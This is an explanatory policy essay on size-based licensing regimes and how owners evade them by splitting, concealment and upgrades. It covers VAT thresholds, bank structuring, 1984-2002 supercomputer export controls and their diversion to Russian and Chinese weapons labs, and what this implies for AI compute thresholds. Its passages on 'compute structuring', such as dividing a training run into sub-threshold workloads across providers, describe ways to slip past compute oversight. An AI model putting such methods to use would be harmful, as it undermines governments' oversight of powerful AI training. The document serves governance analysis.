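# Licensing Concentrated Capacity: How Past Regimes Were Evaded by Splitting, and What That Implies for Compute Regulation

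## Licensing by size, and the ways around it

Under licensing by size, a government applies a licence requirement, reporting duty, tax or ban only to operators whose capacity exceeds a stated threshold. Governments have used this approach for supercomputers, radio spectrum, whisky stills, textile mills and power stations, and some now use it for the chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some owners avoid these rules by splitting, which means dividing what they control into units that each fall below the threshold.

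### Why regulators watch the large units

Big installations are expensive, so few people own them, and they are hard to hide, so a small inspectorate can monitor most of an industry by watching a handful of sites. Japan's value-added tax (VAT) shows how few firms can account for most of the activity. When the tax began in 1989, firms with yearly sales below 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) could use a simplified calculation. *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (Onji, 2009) studied what companies did about that limit, and a 2006 draft of the paper reports that 96.7 percent of businesses qualified but made only 19 percent of the country's turnover. The tax office could therefore spare almost all businesses the full paperwork and still apply it to about four-fifths of turnover.

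Part of the cost of supervising a firm is also the same whatever the firm's size. *Tax Policy and the Missing Middle* (Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson, 2011) finds that with such a fixed cost, it can be best to exempt a sizable number of small firms, even though some larger ones will shrink to get under the cutoff.

The exempt share is not fixed, however. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, argues that small firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm because they are exempt and because the exemption shifts more of the harmful activity to them. One of Kaplow's examples is American manufacturing, where production moved to new small plants that inspectors rarely visited, and air quality seems to have suffered. Kaplow does not conclude that exemptions are a mistake, because a firm that shrinks to escape a rule does more harm per unit of output but also makes fewer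 units, and the net effect can go either way. An owner who splits a firm escapes the rule while keeping the full output, so no drop in output offsets the extra harm per unit.

### What to count, and what to add together

Regulators can seldom measure harm directly, so they use a proxy measure, a quantity they can count instead. To limit manure in rivers, American officials count hogs. A 2003 federal rule automatically covered any farm with 2,500 or more hogs of at least 55 pounds. *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) studies the effects of that threshold. Until 2006, computer export rules used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) as their measure.

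The standard defence against splitting is an aggregation rule, which applies the threshold to the total of separate units rather than to each one. American banks, for example, must report cash transactions above $10,000. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. The rule therefore misses transactions that the bank doesn't know are connected, as well as those spread over several days or several banks.

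Deciding whose units to add together is harder, because companies are cheap to form. Japan's provisions against splitting depended on who had financed the new company, who held its shares and what it did, and Onji judged that firms could easily arrange their affairs to pass these tests. Britain's test is broader. HMRC's *Disaggregation*, the UK tax authority's guidance on businesses that split to stay off the VAT register, requires officers to consider the financial, economic and organisational links between the parts. This is close to a test of de facto control, meaning power over a business that comes from money, contracts or management rather than formal ownership.

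### Five responses

Suppose a government requires a licence for any pump that draws more than 100 litres a second from a river, and inspectors judge a pump's capacity by the width of its intake pipe. An owner who wants to draw more than 100 litres a second without getting a licence has five options.

- Splitting: a farm that needs 270 litres a second buys three 90-litre pumps and puts each in its own company.
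- Distribution, which means spreading capacity over many sites or operators, whether or not anyone joins it up again to do one task: a bottling firm pays forty households along the bank to run small pumps that fill one reservoir.
- Redesign to score low on the proxy measure: an engineer fits a narrow pipe to a much faster pump.
- False or borrowed identity: a landowner whom the ministry has already refused applies in a cousin's name.
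- Moving abroad: the owner sets up on the opposite bank, which belongs to another country.

Owners can combine these methods. An owner who splits a business into forty companies, for example, tends to need forty names. Redesign is the easiest method to overlook, because the regulator's own figures look good. Naugler (2026) models a Vietnamese law that sharply raised penalties for firms with ten or more formally contracted, paid employees. In the model, those firms have a reason to shift towards workers whom the law does not count.

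### Evasion, avoidance and staying small

Evasion means breaking a rule, while avoidance means keeping to its letter but defeating its purpose. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) defines avoidance in nearly those words and estimates it separately from evasion. The same act can be either one, depending on how legislators drafted the rule. An owner who puts three pumps in three companies is avoiding the rule if it applies to each pump separately, but evading it if the rule counts pumps under common control together and the owner conceals that control.

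American banking law goes further by making the splitting itself an offence, called structuring. According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from the council of US bank regulators, a person who breaks up a large cash sum to avoid the report commits structuring even if no single bank receives more than $10,000 in a day. The offence depends on purpose, though, which small sums do not prove. The guidance warns bank staff not to assume that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday is structuring. British VAT officers have less to prove. Under HMRC's guidance, they must show that an artificial separation resulted in avoidance of VAT, but not that anybody intended it.

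Many operators are small for legitimate reasons. A farmer who wants 95 litres a second and buys a 95-litre pump has neither evaded nor avoided anything. Nor has a farmer who wanted 110 but bought a smaller pump to avoid needing a licence, because the total capacity that farmer controls really is below the threshold. Sneeringer and Key do call this second choice avoidance, though they treat it as a lawful form of compliance. Businesses also split for legitimate reasons. When a firm asks to leave the VAT register because its turnover has fallen, HMRC's *Cancellation in particular cases* requires officers who suspect a contrived split to find out whether the business has genuinely separated before they cancel its registration.

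All of this can look the same from outside because it shows up as bunching, an excess of units just below a threshold. France regulates firms much more heavily from 50 employees, and Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, observe that many French firms have exactly 49. Sneeringer and Key found a smooth spread of hog-farm sizes before the 2003 rule and a sharp break at 2,500 head by 2007; about 8 percent of the potentially regulated farms near the line had stayed just under it. Economists use the amount of bunching to infer how much a rule costs those it regulates. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021), which concerns companies that hold down the value of their publicly traded shares to stay under regulatory limits, argues that a costless rule would cause no bunching and an expensive one would cause a lot.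 Thresholds do not always cause bunching, and Naugler found none below Vietnam's ten-employee line.

Firms may cluster below a threshold because they shrank or because they split. To tell the two apart, Onji looked for new companies, and estimated that the tax had influenced the founding of 10.7 to 12.7 percent of the new corporations in the sampled business groups between July 1988 and March 1991. One producer of television advertisements had split into four companies.

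### Why AI compute invites the comparison

Compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, looks like a good candidate for licensing by size. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data and algorithms are very easy to copy, while chips are physical objects. Their holders can deny others access to them, and regulators can count them. Regulators can also detect chips in bulk, because a large training run needs thousands of them and a great deal of electricity. The supply chain is very narrow as well. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds. The paper cites an estimate that in 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts, probably including the one where GPT-4 was trained. Single owners have since gathered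 very large numbers of chips. In September, Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceXAI was nearing 1.44 million AI processors in operation and was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to run them.

Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations, while a machine's speed is the number it performs per second. A cluster is a set of computers joined to work on one task, and the links between its processors or computers are called the interconnect. Developers have usually kept a cluster in one place because communication over distance is slow and costly, but that is changing for reasons unrelated to regulation. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reported in November that shortages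 of power and cooling were pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were pursuing networks to link sites across regions. Such networks would work equally well for a developer splitting a cluster to avoid licensing.

Several governments have written FLOP thresholds into law or policy, using total training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), such thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and the models that people can train below the threshold are not dangerous. Splitting threatens the first condition. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) describes "compute structuring", named after the banking offence, in which a developer divides a training run into smaller workloads and runs them in parallel at different cloud providers.

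### When splitting pays

Let Q be the capacity a party wants and T the threshold, and suppose that a unit of exactly T escapes the rule. The party then needs at least Q/T units, rounded up to a whole number. Splitting pays when

S + J + pF < C

S is the value of the economies of scale lost by splitting, since cost per unit of output falls as a plant or machine grows. J is the cost of joining the units to do one job. The chance of getting caught is p and the penalty is F, so pF is the expected penalty. C is the cost of complying, including fees, paperwork, delay and the loss of whatever the licence conditions forbid.

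An invented company wants 1,000 units of computing capacity, and the licensing threshold is 150. To avoid the licence, it would have to split the capacity across seven sites (1,000 / 150 = 6.67, rounded up). Each of the six sites after the first would add $2 million in duplicated buildings and staff and need a $3 million link to the others, so S is $12 million and J is $18 million. There is no aggregation rule, so splitting is lawful and the expected penalty is zero. Splitting would cost $30 million in total and compliance would cost $25 million, so the company applies for the licence.

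The later rows of the table all assume that a link has fallen to $1 million.

| Situation | S | J | pF | Total ($ million) | Cheaper choice (C = 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links at $3 million, no aggregation rule | 12 | 18 | 0 | 30 | Licence |
| Links at $1 million, no aggregation rule | 12 | 6 | 0 | 18 | Split |
| Aggregation rule, 1 in 4 caught, $60 million fine | 12 | 6 | 15 | 33 | Licence |
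| Aggregation rule, 1 in 10 caught, $60 million fine | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 | Split |
| No aggregation rule, threshold cut to 75 | 26 | 13 | 0 | 39 | Licence |

If interconnect gets cheaper, a company that used to comply will split its capacity instead, even if the law stays the same. The aggregation rule counts seven sites under common control as one site of 1,000 units, so splitting helps only a company that hides the control and risks a fine. With these numbers, the regulator must catch about 12 percent of offenders before the licence becomes the cheaper choice. Halving the threshold also restores compliance, because splitting into fourteen sites costs too much, but it brings many small operators under a rule that was not meant for them. *The Closing Window* raises the same objection to lowering the size below which clusters escape monitoring, because doing so would make tracking compute harder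 and more intrusive.

The compliance cost, C, can come mostly from paperwork, as in Finland, where *The Effects of Size-Based Regulation on Small Firms* (2016) traces bunching below the VAT threshold to the burden of reporting rather than the tax rate. If a government refuses the licence altogether, C is everything the capacity was worth to its owner, and splitting can be worthwhile even if it wastes a great deal. In Japan, tax gains of roughly $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company were enough to prompt splitting. Onji found that groups commonly separated their transport divisions, which can run fairly independently of the rest of production, so J must have been close to zero.

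The inequality also leaves out the option of building one large unlicensed site and risking detection. In Sneeringer and Key's model of farms, an owner above the threshold complies only if compliance costs less than the expected fine, so an owner who sees no chance of detection never complies. Where enforcement is that weak, owners don't need to split their sites to avoid the cost of licensing.

For AI, the number of pieces a training run can be split into is less informative than how hard those pieces are to coordinate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) relays a calculation by the research organisation RAND that a developer could in theory disguise the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as 58 runs of 10²² FLOP each. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show how hard the 58 runs would be to coordinate. Kryś and colleagues give a real example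 of coordination in INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, which needed to synchronise its scattered machines only once every 38 minutes.

Regulators could try to keep it difficult to join separate groups of chips. One proposal that Ansari reviews would hold communication between chips below one gigabyte a second outside an approved group. Ansari considers such limits speculative when designers would have to build them into the chip, and cites a warning that newer training methods can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

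## How supercomputer exports were licensed, 1984 to 2002

The United States has already tried regulating the links between computers as well as the computers themselves. In 2001 its export control list covered equipment designed to connect separate machines at more than 1.25 gigabytes a second, close to the limit of one gigabyte a second that Ansari reviews for AI chips. That entry was part of a licensing system that began in 1984, when the United States and Japan were the main makers of supercomputers.

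### A short list of very large machines

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, already covered sales to communist countries. The United States and its allies had set it up in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc, and members could block one another's exports. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every American computer bound for a communist country needed explicit government approval. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US Commerce and Defense departments, describes how the personal computer ended that policy. Companies around the world were making millions of small machines and selling them through countless channels, so in January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped trying to control models such as the IBM PC-XT.

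Supercomputer exports remained controlled, but CoCom did not cover sales to non-communist countries, and Japanese companies had begun to compete with American ones. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate sales to those countries. For seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest models and published no regulations. A buyer might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance, software that audited the computer's activity, or limits on who could use it.

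This informal system worked until the mid- to late 1980s. Johnston (1998) explains in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that early supercomputers were hard to acquire and run in secret because they were large, their makers produced few of them, and buyers needed the maker's help for a long time after delivery. Then other ways of reaching the same speed appeared, and manufacturers who could not tell which products the government would stop began to press for a written definition. In December 1988 the Commerce Department proposed 160 million floating-point operations a second, the peak speed of the Cray-1. In 1991 the United States and Japan dropped the list of named models and agreed on a threshold of 195 MTOPS.

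CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control. In July 1996, 33 countries approved a much weaker successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, explains that members share a list of sensitive goods and report their sales, but each government makes its own licensing decisions, so one member may sell what another has just refused to sell. In December 2000 the members agreed to raise the threshold for computer controls to 28,000 MTOPS. The United States raised its threshold from 6,500 to that level in March 2002 (Federal Register, 2002).

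### Turning many processors into one number

Applying a threshold in MTOPS requires a method for rating a machine that contains many processors. CoCom adopted one in 1990, composite theoretical performance (CTP). An exporter could calculate CTP from hardware specifications alone, without running any software. *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the American control list as it stood in 2001, gives the calculation in three steps.

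1. Find the rate R of each computing element, which is typically a single arithmetic unit. For a unit that works on decimal numbers, R is the larger of 1/(time per addition) and 1/(time per multiplication), with times in microseconds. A unit that needs 0.002 microseconds for either operation has an R of 500.
2. Adjust for word length (WL), the number of bits in each number the unit handles: TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96). A 64-bit unit keeps its full rate, and a 32-bit unit keeps two-thirds of it.
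3. Add the elements together, fastest first, with a discount on all but the first: CTP = TP1 + C2 × TP2 + ... + Cn × TPn.

The discount C depends on how closely the hardware connects the elements. If they share memory, C is 0.75. If they have separate memories and exchange data over channels, C is 0.75 for the 2nd to 32nd elements, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 beyond that. Slow channels reduce it further: the exporter multiplies C by the channel speed in megabytes a second divided by 20, up to a maximum of one. (The 2nd to 12th elements escape this reduction if each is faster than 50 MTOPS.)

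If every element is a 64-bit unit rated at 500 MTOPS, seventeen of them sharing memory score 500 + 16 × 375 = 6,500. That is the control threshold in the 2001 list, so an eighteenth takes the machine over it. A hundred of the same units with separate memories and 20-megabyte channels score 500 + 11,625 + 9,600 + 8,100 = 29,825.

If the same hundred units were in a hundred workstations on an office network, the score would be 500, because under a note in the list, exporters were not to add up elements that communicated over local area networks, wide area networks or any connection implemented by software. They had to add elements together only if those elements shared memory or used hardware specially designed to make them work together. The CTP formula therefore aggregated capacity according to the type of link, regardless of who owned the machines or what they were doing.

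There was a technical case for not counting networked machines together. Goodman and colleagues reported that the networks joining workstations were usually ten to a hundred times worse than a supercomputer's internal links, in both capacity and delay. Such clusters did well on jobs that divide into nearly independent parts, such as image analysis, but less well on others, such as weather prediction. For many tasks, J, the cost of joining the pieces in the earlier inequality, was still high. Counting networked machines together would also have classified many ordinary offices as supercomputer sites. As networks improved, buyers gained more from the exclusion.

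### Controls on parts and links

A buyer could also try to import a large machine in pieces. The 2001 list therefore controlled electronic assemblies, such as processor boards, if the manufacturer had specially designed them to combine into a computer above the limit. The control applied even if the exporter shipped the assemblies separately and each one was below the limit. Assemblies for a product line whose largest version stayed under the limit were exempt.

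The entry on links, with its threshold of 1.25 gigabytes a second, covered equipment specially designed to connect separate computers. It did not cover the wiring inside a machine, passive connecting equipment or network access controllers, which included the interfaces computers use to join a local network. The threshold was also far above the speed of ordinary networks. FDDI, a conventional way to link workstations in 1995, carried 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) a second, one-hundredth of the threshold. The entry therefore did little to stop anyone from joining workstations over an office network.

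Upgrades after delivery were another gap in the controls. The March 2002 rule barred exporters from using the main licence exemption for parts they knew would raise a machine's speed above the limit for its destination. Like the American rule on adding up cash transactions, this restriction depended on what the exporter knew.

### Looking for a threshold that could hold

By 1993 the 195-MTOPS threshold was restricting sales of engineering workstations, which few people would have called supercomputers. When Bill Clinton first visited Silicon Valley after winning the presidency, a Silicon Graphics employee challenged him to raise the limit because her company's workstations now exceeded it. The administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept no more than 1,500, which became the threshold in February 1994.

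Goodman and colleagues tried to replace this bargaining with a method. They looked first for a lower bound, the speed below which control is futile because governments and manufacturers cannot keep track of the machines at a cost they are willing to bear. It depends on several practical features:

- how small the machine is and how easily its owner can upgrade it
- how many units are in use (companies' estimates of when they lose track ranged from about 200 to several thousand)
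- whether the maker sells directly or through dealers
- how much the cheapest version costs, since many university and company departments can spend up to about half a million dollars on their own authority
- how old the model is, because a second-hand market develops about two years after launch.

The fastest machines judged uncontrollable in a 1995 study were multiprocessor servers such as the Silicon Graphics Challenge. A customer could buy a small version below the licensing threshold for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then add processor boards without the maker's help. The study put the lower bound for a workable threshold at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and projected that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000.

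The upper bound for the threshold came from the military uses that the policy was meant to deny to other countries. The study found that one group of research and weapons-design tasks started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another group of military operations, including defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. That left room for a threshold between roughly 5,000 and 7,000 in 1995. But the study forecast that machines whose export could not be controlled would be fast enough for the first group within about two years. It recommended a review at least every twelve months.

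### Four tiers of countries

The administration used the study's findings when it rewrote the rules in January 1996. The new system sorted countries into four tiers by criteria including their weapons programmes, their own export controls and their relations with the United States.

| Tier | Examples | Licence required in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (28 countries) | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | None |
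| 2 (106 countries) | Latin America, South Korea, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 (50 countries) | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related users, above 7,000 for civilian users |
| 4 (7 countries) | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Virtual embargo |

An American company with an order for a 5,000-MTOPS server could thus ship it to any buyer in Germany or Brazil without a licence. It could also ship the server without a licence to a Chinese bank, but not to a Chinese weapons laboratory. The company had to decide which kind of buyer it was dealing with. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that this could be particularly difficult in China, where telling the two apart sometimes took information that only the government had.

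As a result, the Commerce Department approved 42 computer export licences in fiscal year 1997, down from 395 in 1995, while exports of high-performance computers rose from 301 machines to 3,330. China received 77 of these computers between January 1996 and September 1997, all without individual licences. Their combined rating was 239,037 MTOPS, about 34 times the civilian limit for a single machine. The limit applied to each computer separately, and the rules did not cap the total capacity a buyer or country could accumulate.

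GAO was unconvinced by the evidence behind the change. It found that the Stanford study had not measured how widely computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS had spread, or calculated what it would cost to control them. The study also did not include the assessment the government had requested of how countries of concern could use such machines. Its principal author replied that the necessary data did not exist. Officials could not explain why they had chosen a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS for military users when the study had described anything below 4,000 as uncontrollable.

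GAO also checked whether tier 3 countries could buy equivalent computers elsewhere, and concluded that machines above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to them from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The Commerce Department called this test a Cold War concept that made little sense in a global market. The disagreement was partly about what to measure, because a country with no foreign supplier might still obtain American machines second-hand, which was the leakage that worried Goodman and colleagues. GAO's scepticism about upgrades did have some basis. It asked government agencies for cases in which a country of concern had illegally increased the power of an exported computer, and they provided none.

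The lack of a threat assessment mattered more. The Department of Energy did not complete a study of how other countries could use fast computers in nuclear weapons work until June 1998, two and a half years after the rules changed. The study indicated that India and Pakistan, which had just tested nuclear devices, might now make better use of machines rated at only 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Those speeds were all below the civilian limit, and some were below the military one.

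### Ten days' notice and a visit

In 1997 it emerged that American computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and Chinese sites with possible military links. That November, Congress tightened the export rules through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The government had ten days to respond, and if the Secretary of Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected, the exporter needed a licence. This returned some of the work of checking buyers to officials with access to intelligence.

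The act also required the Commerce Department to verify every such computer after shipment, usually by sending an official to see it. The official could confirm that the computer was still where it should be, but not what it was being used for. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that users could easily conceal a computer's purpose, and that the inspectors had no computer-specific training. China did not allow visits until it reportedly agreed to them in June 1998. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were outstanding, some for computers that were no longer fast enough to need control.

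Raising the notification level was slow because the president had to justify the new level to Congress in writing, covering foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security, and then wait six months. An increase announced in July 1999 took effect on 1 February 2000, and the administration announced the next increase the same day.

### Following the mass market

The table shows the licence threshold, which from 1996 is the one for tier 3 countries. Dates from 1999 onwards are announcement dates.

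| Date | Licence required above (MTOPS) | Ordinary hardware of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Some workstations exceeded 195 by 1993 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Multiprocessor servers: 4,000 to 5,000 (1995) |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Pentium II personal computer: 408 (1998) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | |
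| January 2001 | 85,000 | |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | One Itanium chip: 6,500; a 32-processor server: 190,000 |

The separate limit for military users ended in 2000, although buyers working on nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes still needed a licence. In January 2001 Clinton merged tier 2 into tier 1, which removed the limit for most of the world. McLoughlin and Fergusson date the start of the 190,000 limit to 5 March 2002, but a Federal Register rule that took effect the same day still gave the limit as 85,000.

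The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, but much less when measured in ordinary processors. By simple division, without the CTP discounts, the 7,000 limit still in force in 1998 equaled about 17 Pentium II computers, and the 190,000 limit of 2002 about 29 Itanium chips. Regulators were in effect trying to keep the limit just above the multiprocessor machines that businesses commonly bought. The Itanium reportedly prompted the last increase, which set the limit at the rating of one popular server.

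Regulators had little choice but to raise the licensing threshold once supercomputers and office machines began to use the same parts. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) pointed out in *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian paper, that manufacturers had made the leading microprocessors in batches of 100,000 or more, and that tens or hundreds would fit in a suitcase. A threshold low enough to restrict a machine made from a few of these chips would have required licences for a large commercial market. American companies lobbied hard against such a threshold because they expected to lose sales to foreign competitors.

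As the threshold rose, it lost its connection with the harm it was supposed to prevent. GAO testified to the Senate in May 2000 that the administration based its increases on the computing power available, not on assessments of what other countries could do with it. President Clinton concluded in January 2001 that no meaningful standard for these controls remained, but the 1998 act required him to keep them, so he recommended that his successor seek repeal of the act's requirements. The House of Representatives rejected repeal by 217 votes to 207 in May 2003. A year later, most new desktop computers had ratings between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, roughly thirty to sixty times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1992.

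## How buyers got around the supercomputer thresholds

On 13 January 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, announced that his ministry had acquired American supercomputers for its nuclear weapons laboratories. Diamond (1997), in *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs*, counted four Silicon Graphics servers and one IBM system. Three months earlier, the Commerce Department had rejected Russian attempts to buy similar machines. IBM's sale went ahead because nobody told the government who the customer was. Silicon Graphics did not declare its customer either, and it sold machines that the buyer could enlarge after delivery. Meanwhile, researchers in many countries were learning to replace supercomputers by linking ordinary computers that needed no licence.

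### Seventeen computers for Arzamas-16

The Russian laboratories had first tried to buy with a licence. In the autumn of 1995 two American manufacturers, which the press named as IBM and Convex, applied to sell computers to Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's main centres for designing nuclear weapons. The stated purpose was to monitor pollution of groundwater and the atmosphere. *Sales of High Performance Computers to Russia's Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (Johnson 1997), a GAO official's testimony to Congress, reports that in 1996 the Russian ministry also asked for a faster Convex machine, and said that this one would help maintain the nuclear stockpile while the others did civilian work. The Commerce Department returned the pending applications without action, which blocked the sales without formally refusing them. In the earlier inequality, C was now the computers' full value to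 the laboratories.

IBM's Russian subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, supplied computers to Arzamas-16 anyway in late 1996 and early 1997. In July 1998 it pleaded guilty to 17 counts. According to the Justice Department statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *IBM Computer Exports Violation* (1998), it admitted having reason to believe that the laboratory would use the computers in work on nuclear explosives. The court fined it $8.5 million, the most the law allowed. The Bureau of Export Administration's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998) also reports a civil penalty of $171,000, again the maximum, and a suspended two-year export ban.

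Milhollin's *Testimony* (1997), given to a House committee that November, cites a press report that Arzamas-16 had bought sixteen IBM units rated at about 275 MTOPS each, and apparently also a larger IBM machine, the SP-2, which would make seventeen. Together the sixteen units would perform at about 3,300 MTOPS. This is close to the result of the CTP formula, which usually counts each additional unit at 0.75 of its rating (275 + 15 × 206 = 3,365). Each unit was only slightly faster than a good personal computer of the time, but the set was well above the 2,000 MTOPS at which sales to military users needed a licence.

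The purchase was a case of concealment more than splitting, because the sale got through when the seller kept the government from examining the customer. Dividing the order into small units somewhat resembled splitting, but it gave no legal protection. Johnson explains that exporters needed a licence for any item they knew, or had reason to know, would go into nuclear explosive work, and that rule had no size threshold.

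Enforcement came late and partly by luck. Diamond reported that a European middleman had arranged the purchase of the main IBM system for about $7 million, and that IBM's Washington office said it knew nothing about it. The fines exceeded that price. But Milhollin, who directed a group that campaigned for tighter controls, doubted that anyone would have known about the Russian sales if Mikhailov had not boasted of them. In the inequality, a maximum fine counts for little if detection depends on the buyer publicizing the purchase. The laboratory also kept the computers for more than two years. The two governments did not announce until September 1999 that the machines had moved to a civilian computing centre in the same city, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*, which gives the number as sixteen.

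A Chinese buyer also used an intermediary. Diamond reported in *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* that Sun Microsystems had sold a computer to a Hong Kong company, which passed it to a weapons laboratory. According to Milhollin, the computer was at the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, which the Chinese army runs. Sun disclosed the diversion only after Congress pressed the Commerce Department to ask the company about its exports. China agreed to return the computer.

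### Small when sold, larger later

Silicon Graphics shipped its four servers to Chelyabinsk-70 in September 1996 for $650,000. The company said that it had checked the buyer against the government's list of banned parties, had received a statement that the machines would model water pollution, and had not known that Chelyabinsk was a nuclear site. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* notes that a 1995 Commerce Department guide for exporters listed the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons". But Milhollin's April *Testimony* (1997) says that when government nuclear experts asked the department in early 1996 to send computer makers a list of sensitive sites in Russia and China, it declined because it did not want to name sites in friendly countries. The department published thirteen names in June 1997, after the scandal.

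Two of the servers had eight processors and two had four. According to Diamond's March 1997 article, the four had a combined capacity of 4,400 MTOPS. But Milhollin and the Wisconsin Project, which had a copy of the company's memorandum to the Commerce Department, say each server could reach that speed with more processors. The second account is almost certainly right, because Johnson testified that the machines would reach about 9,000 MTOPS if the laboratory joined them into one cluster.

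The CTP formula supports this. Silicon Graphics had sold the Chinese Academy of Sciences a larger model from the same product line, with sixteen processors and a speed of about 6,000 MTOPS. Under the formula, that implies about 490 MTOPS for a single processor. If the Russian machines used the same processors, the formula gives these ratings.

| Configuration | Processors | Estimated MTOPS | Reported MTOPS |
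|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Russian server | 4 | 1,590 | |
| Larger Russian server | 8 | 3,060 | |
| All four Russian servers in one cluster | 24 | 8,940 | About 9,000 |
| Chinese Academy machine after planned expansion | 36 | 13,350 | Above 13,000 |

A single server would have needed about twelve processors to reach 4,400 MTOPS. On this estimate, the two smaller servers were below even the 2,000-MTOPS limit for military users when they left the factory, and the laboratory could have almost tripled their speed with processors that Milhollin says needed no licence. A Silicon Graphics vice-president said the company shipped upgrades in January 1997.

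Silicon Graphics eventually pleaded guilty to two felony charges over the four systems, their upgrades and related equipment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (the later name of the Commerce Department's export control agency), the company paid $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties. The civil penalties also covered illegal exports to Israel and missing reports on sales to three other countries. As with IBM, the offence was selling to a nuclear laboratory, but the ease of expanding the systems would have been a problem even if the customer had been a university.

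In December 1996, when computers faster than 10,000 MTOPS needed a licence for export to Hong Kong, Silicon Graphics delivered a machine that ran at 8,840 to the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Almost immediately, the company applied for permission to raise the speed to 11,770. Milhollin concluded that it had intended the higher speed from the start, which is plausible, though he offers only the timing as evidence. The company applied before it crossed the threshold, but by then the customer already had three-quarters of the capacity, and officials could refuse only the rest.

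Evidence of the same practice in mainland China is weaker. Johnston cites press reports from June 1997 that China had hundreds of American computers above 2,000 MTOPS because buyers had ordered machines of about 1,900 MTOPS and added boards. Civilian buyers had little reason to do this, because they could buy machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. It made more sense for military buyers, or for exporters who wanted to avoid the record-keeping that began at 2,000 MTOPS. The reports were hard to check because American inspectors could not visit computers in China until mid-1998.

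The House select committee known as the Cox Committee reported in *High Performance Computers* (1999) that unlicensed American sales to China of computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS rose from 23 in 1996 to 123 in 1997, with another 434 due in the first nine months of 1998. Including 23 licensed machines, China may have received 603 in all. About 77 percent of the exported machines were under 4,000 MTOPS, well below the 7,000 limit, which suggests ordinary demand for mid-range servers rather than mass evasion.

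The committee warned, however, that owners could raise a machine above the threshold after delivery by adding processors or boards. It judged that China had been using American high-performance computers in nuclear weapons work, though it conceded that information on military uses was limited. Machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS could help with two-dimensional models of a warhead, but a complete three-dimensional model needed a million MTOPS or more, far more than these upgrades could provide.

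One proposed remedy was to rate a computer by its attainable performance, meaning its performance with every processor slot filled. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) gives the example of a computer with room for four processors that leaves the factory with one. Under the rules of the time it would probably need no licence, but under the proposal it would be rated as a four-processor machine. This change would have covered the smaller servers at Chelyabinsk, but it would not have stopped an owner from later fitting faster chips in the same slots or joining several complete computers together.

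### Clusters of ordinary computers

A commodity cluster is a set of mass-produced computers joined by network equipment that anyone can buy. The best-known early design was Beowulf. In April 1998 Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, built a Beowulf cluster named Avalon in four days from 70 processors. The Select Committee's technical afterword lists its cost as $150,000 and its speed as 37,905 MTOPS. The limit for a civilian buyer in China or Russia was then 7,000 MTOPS.

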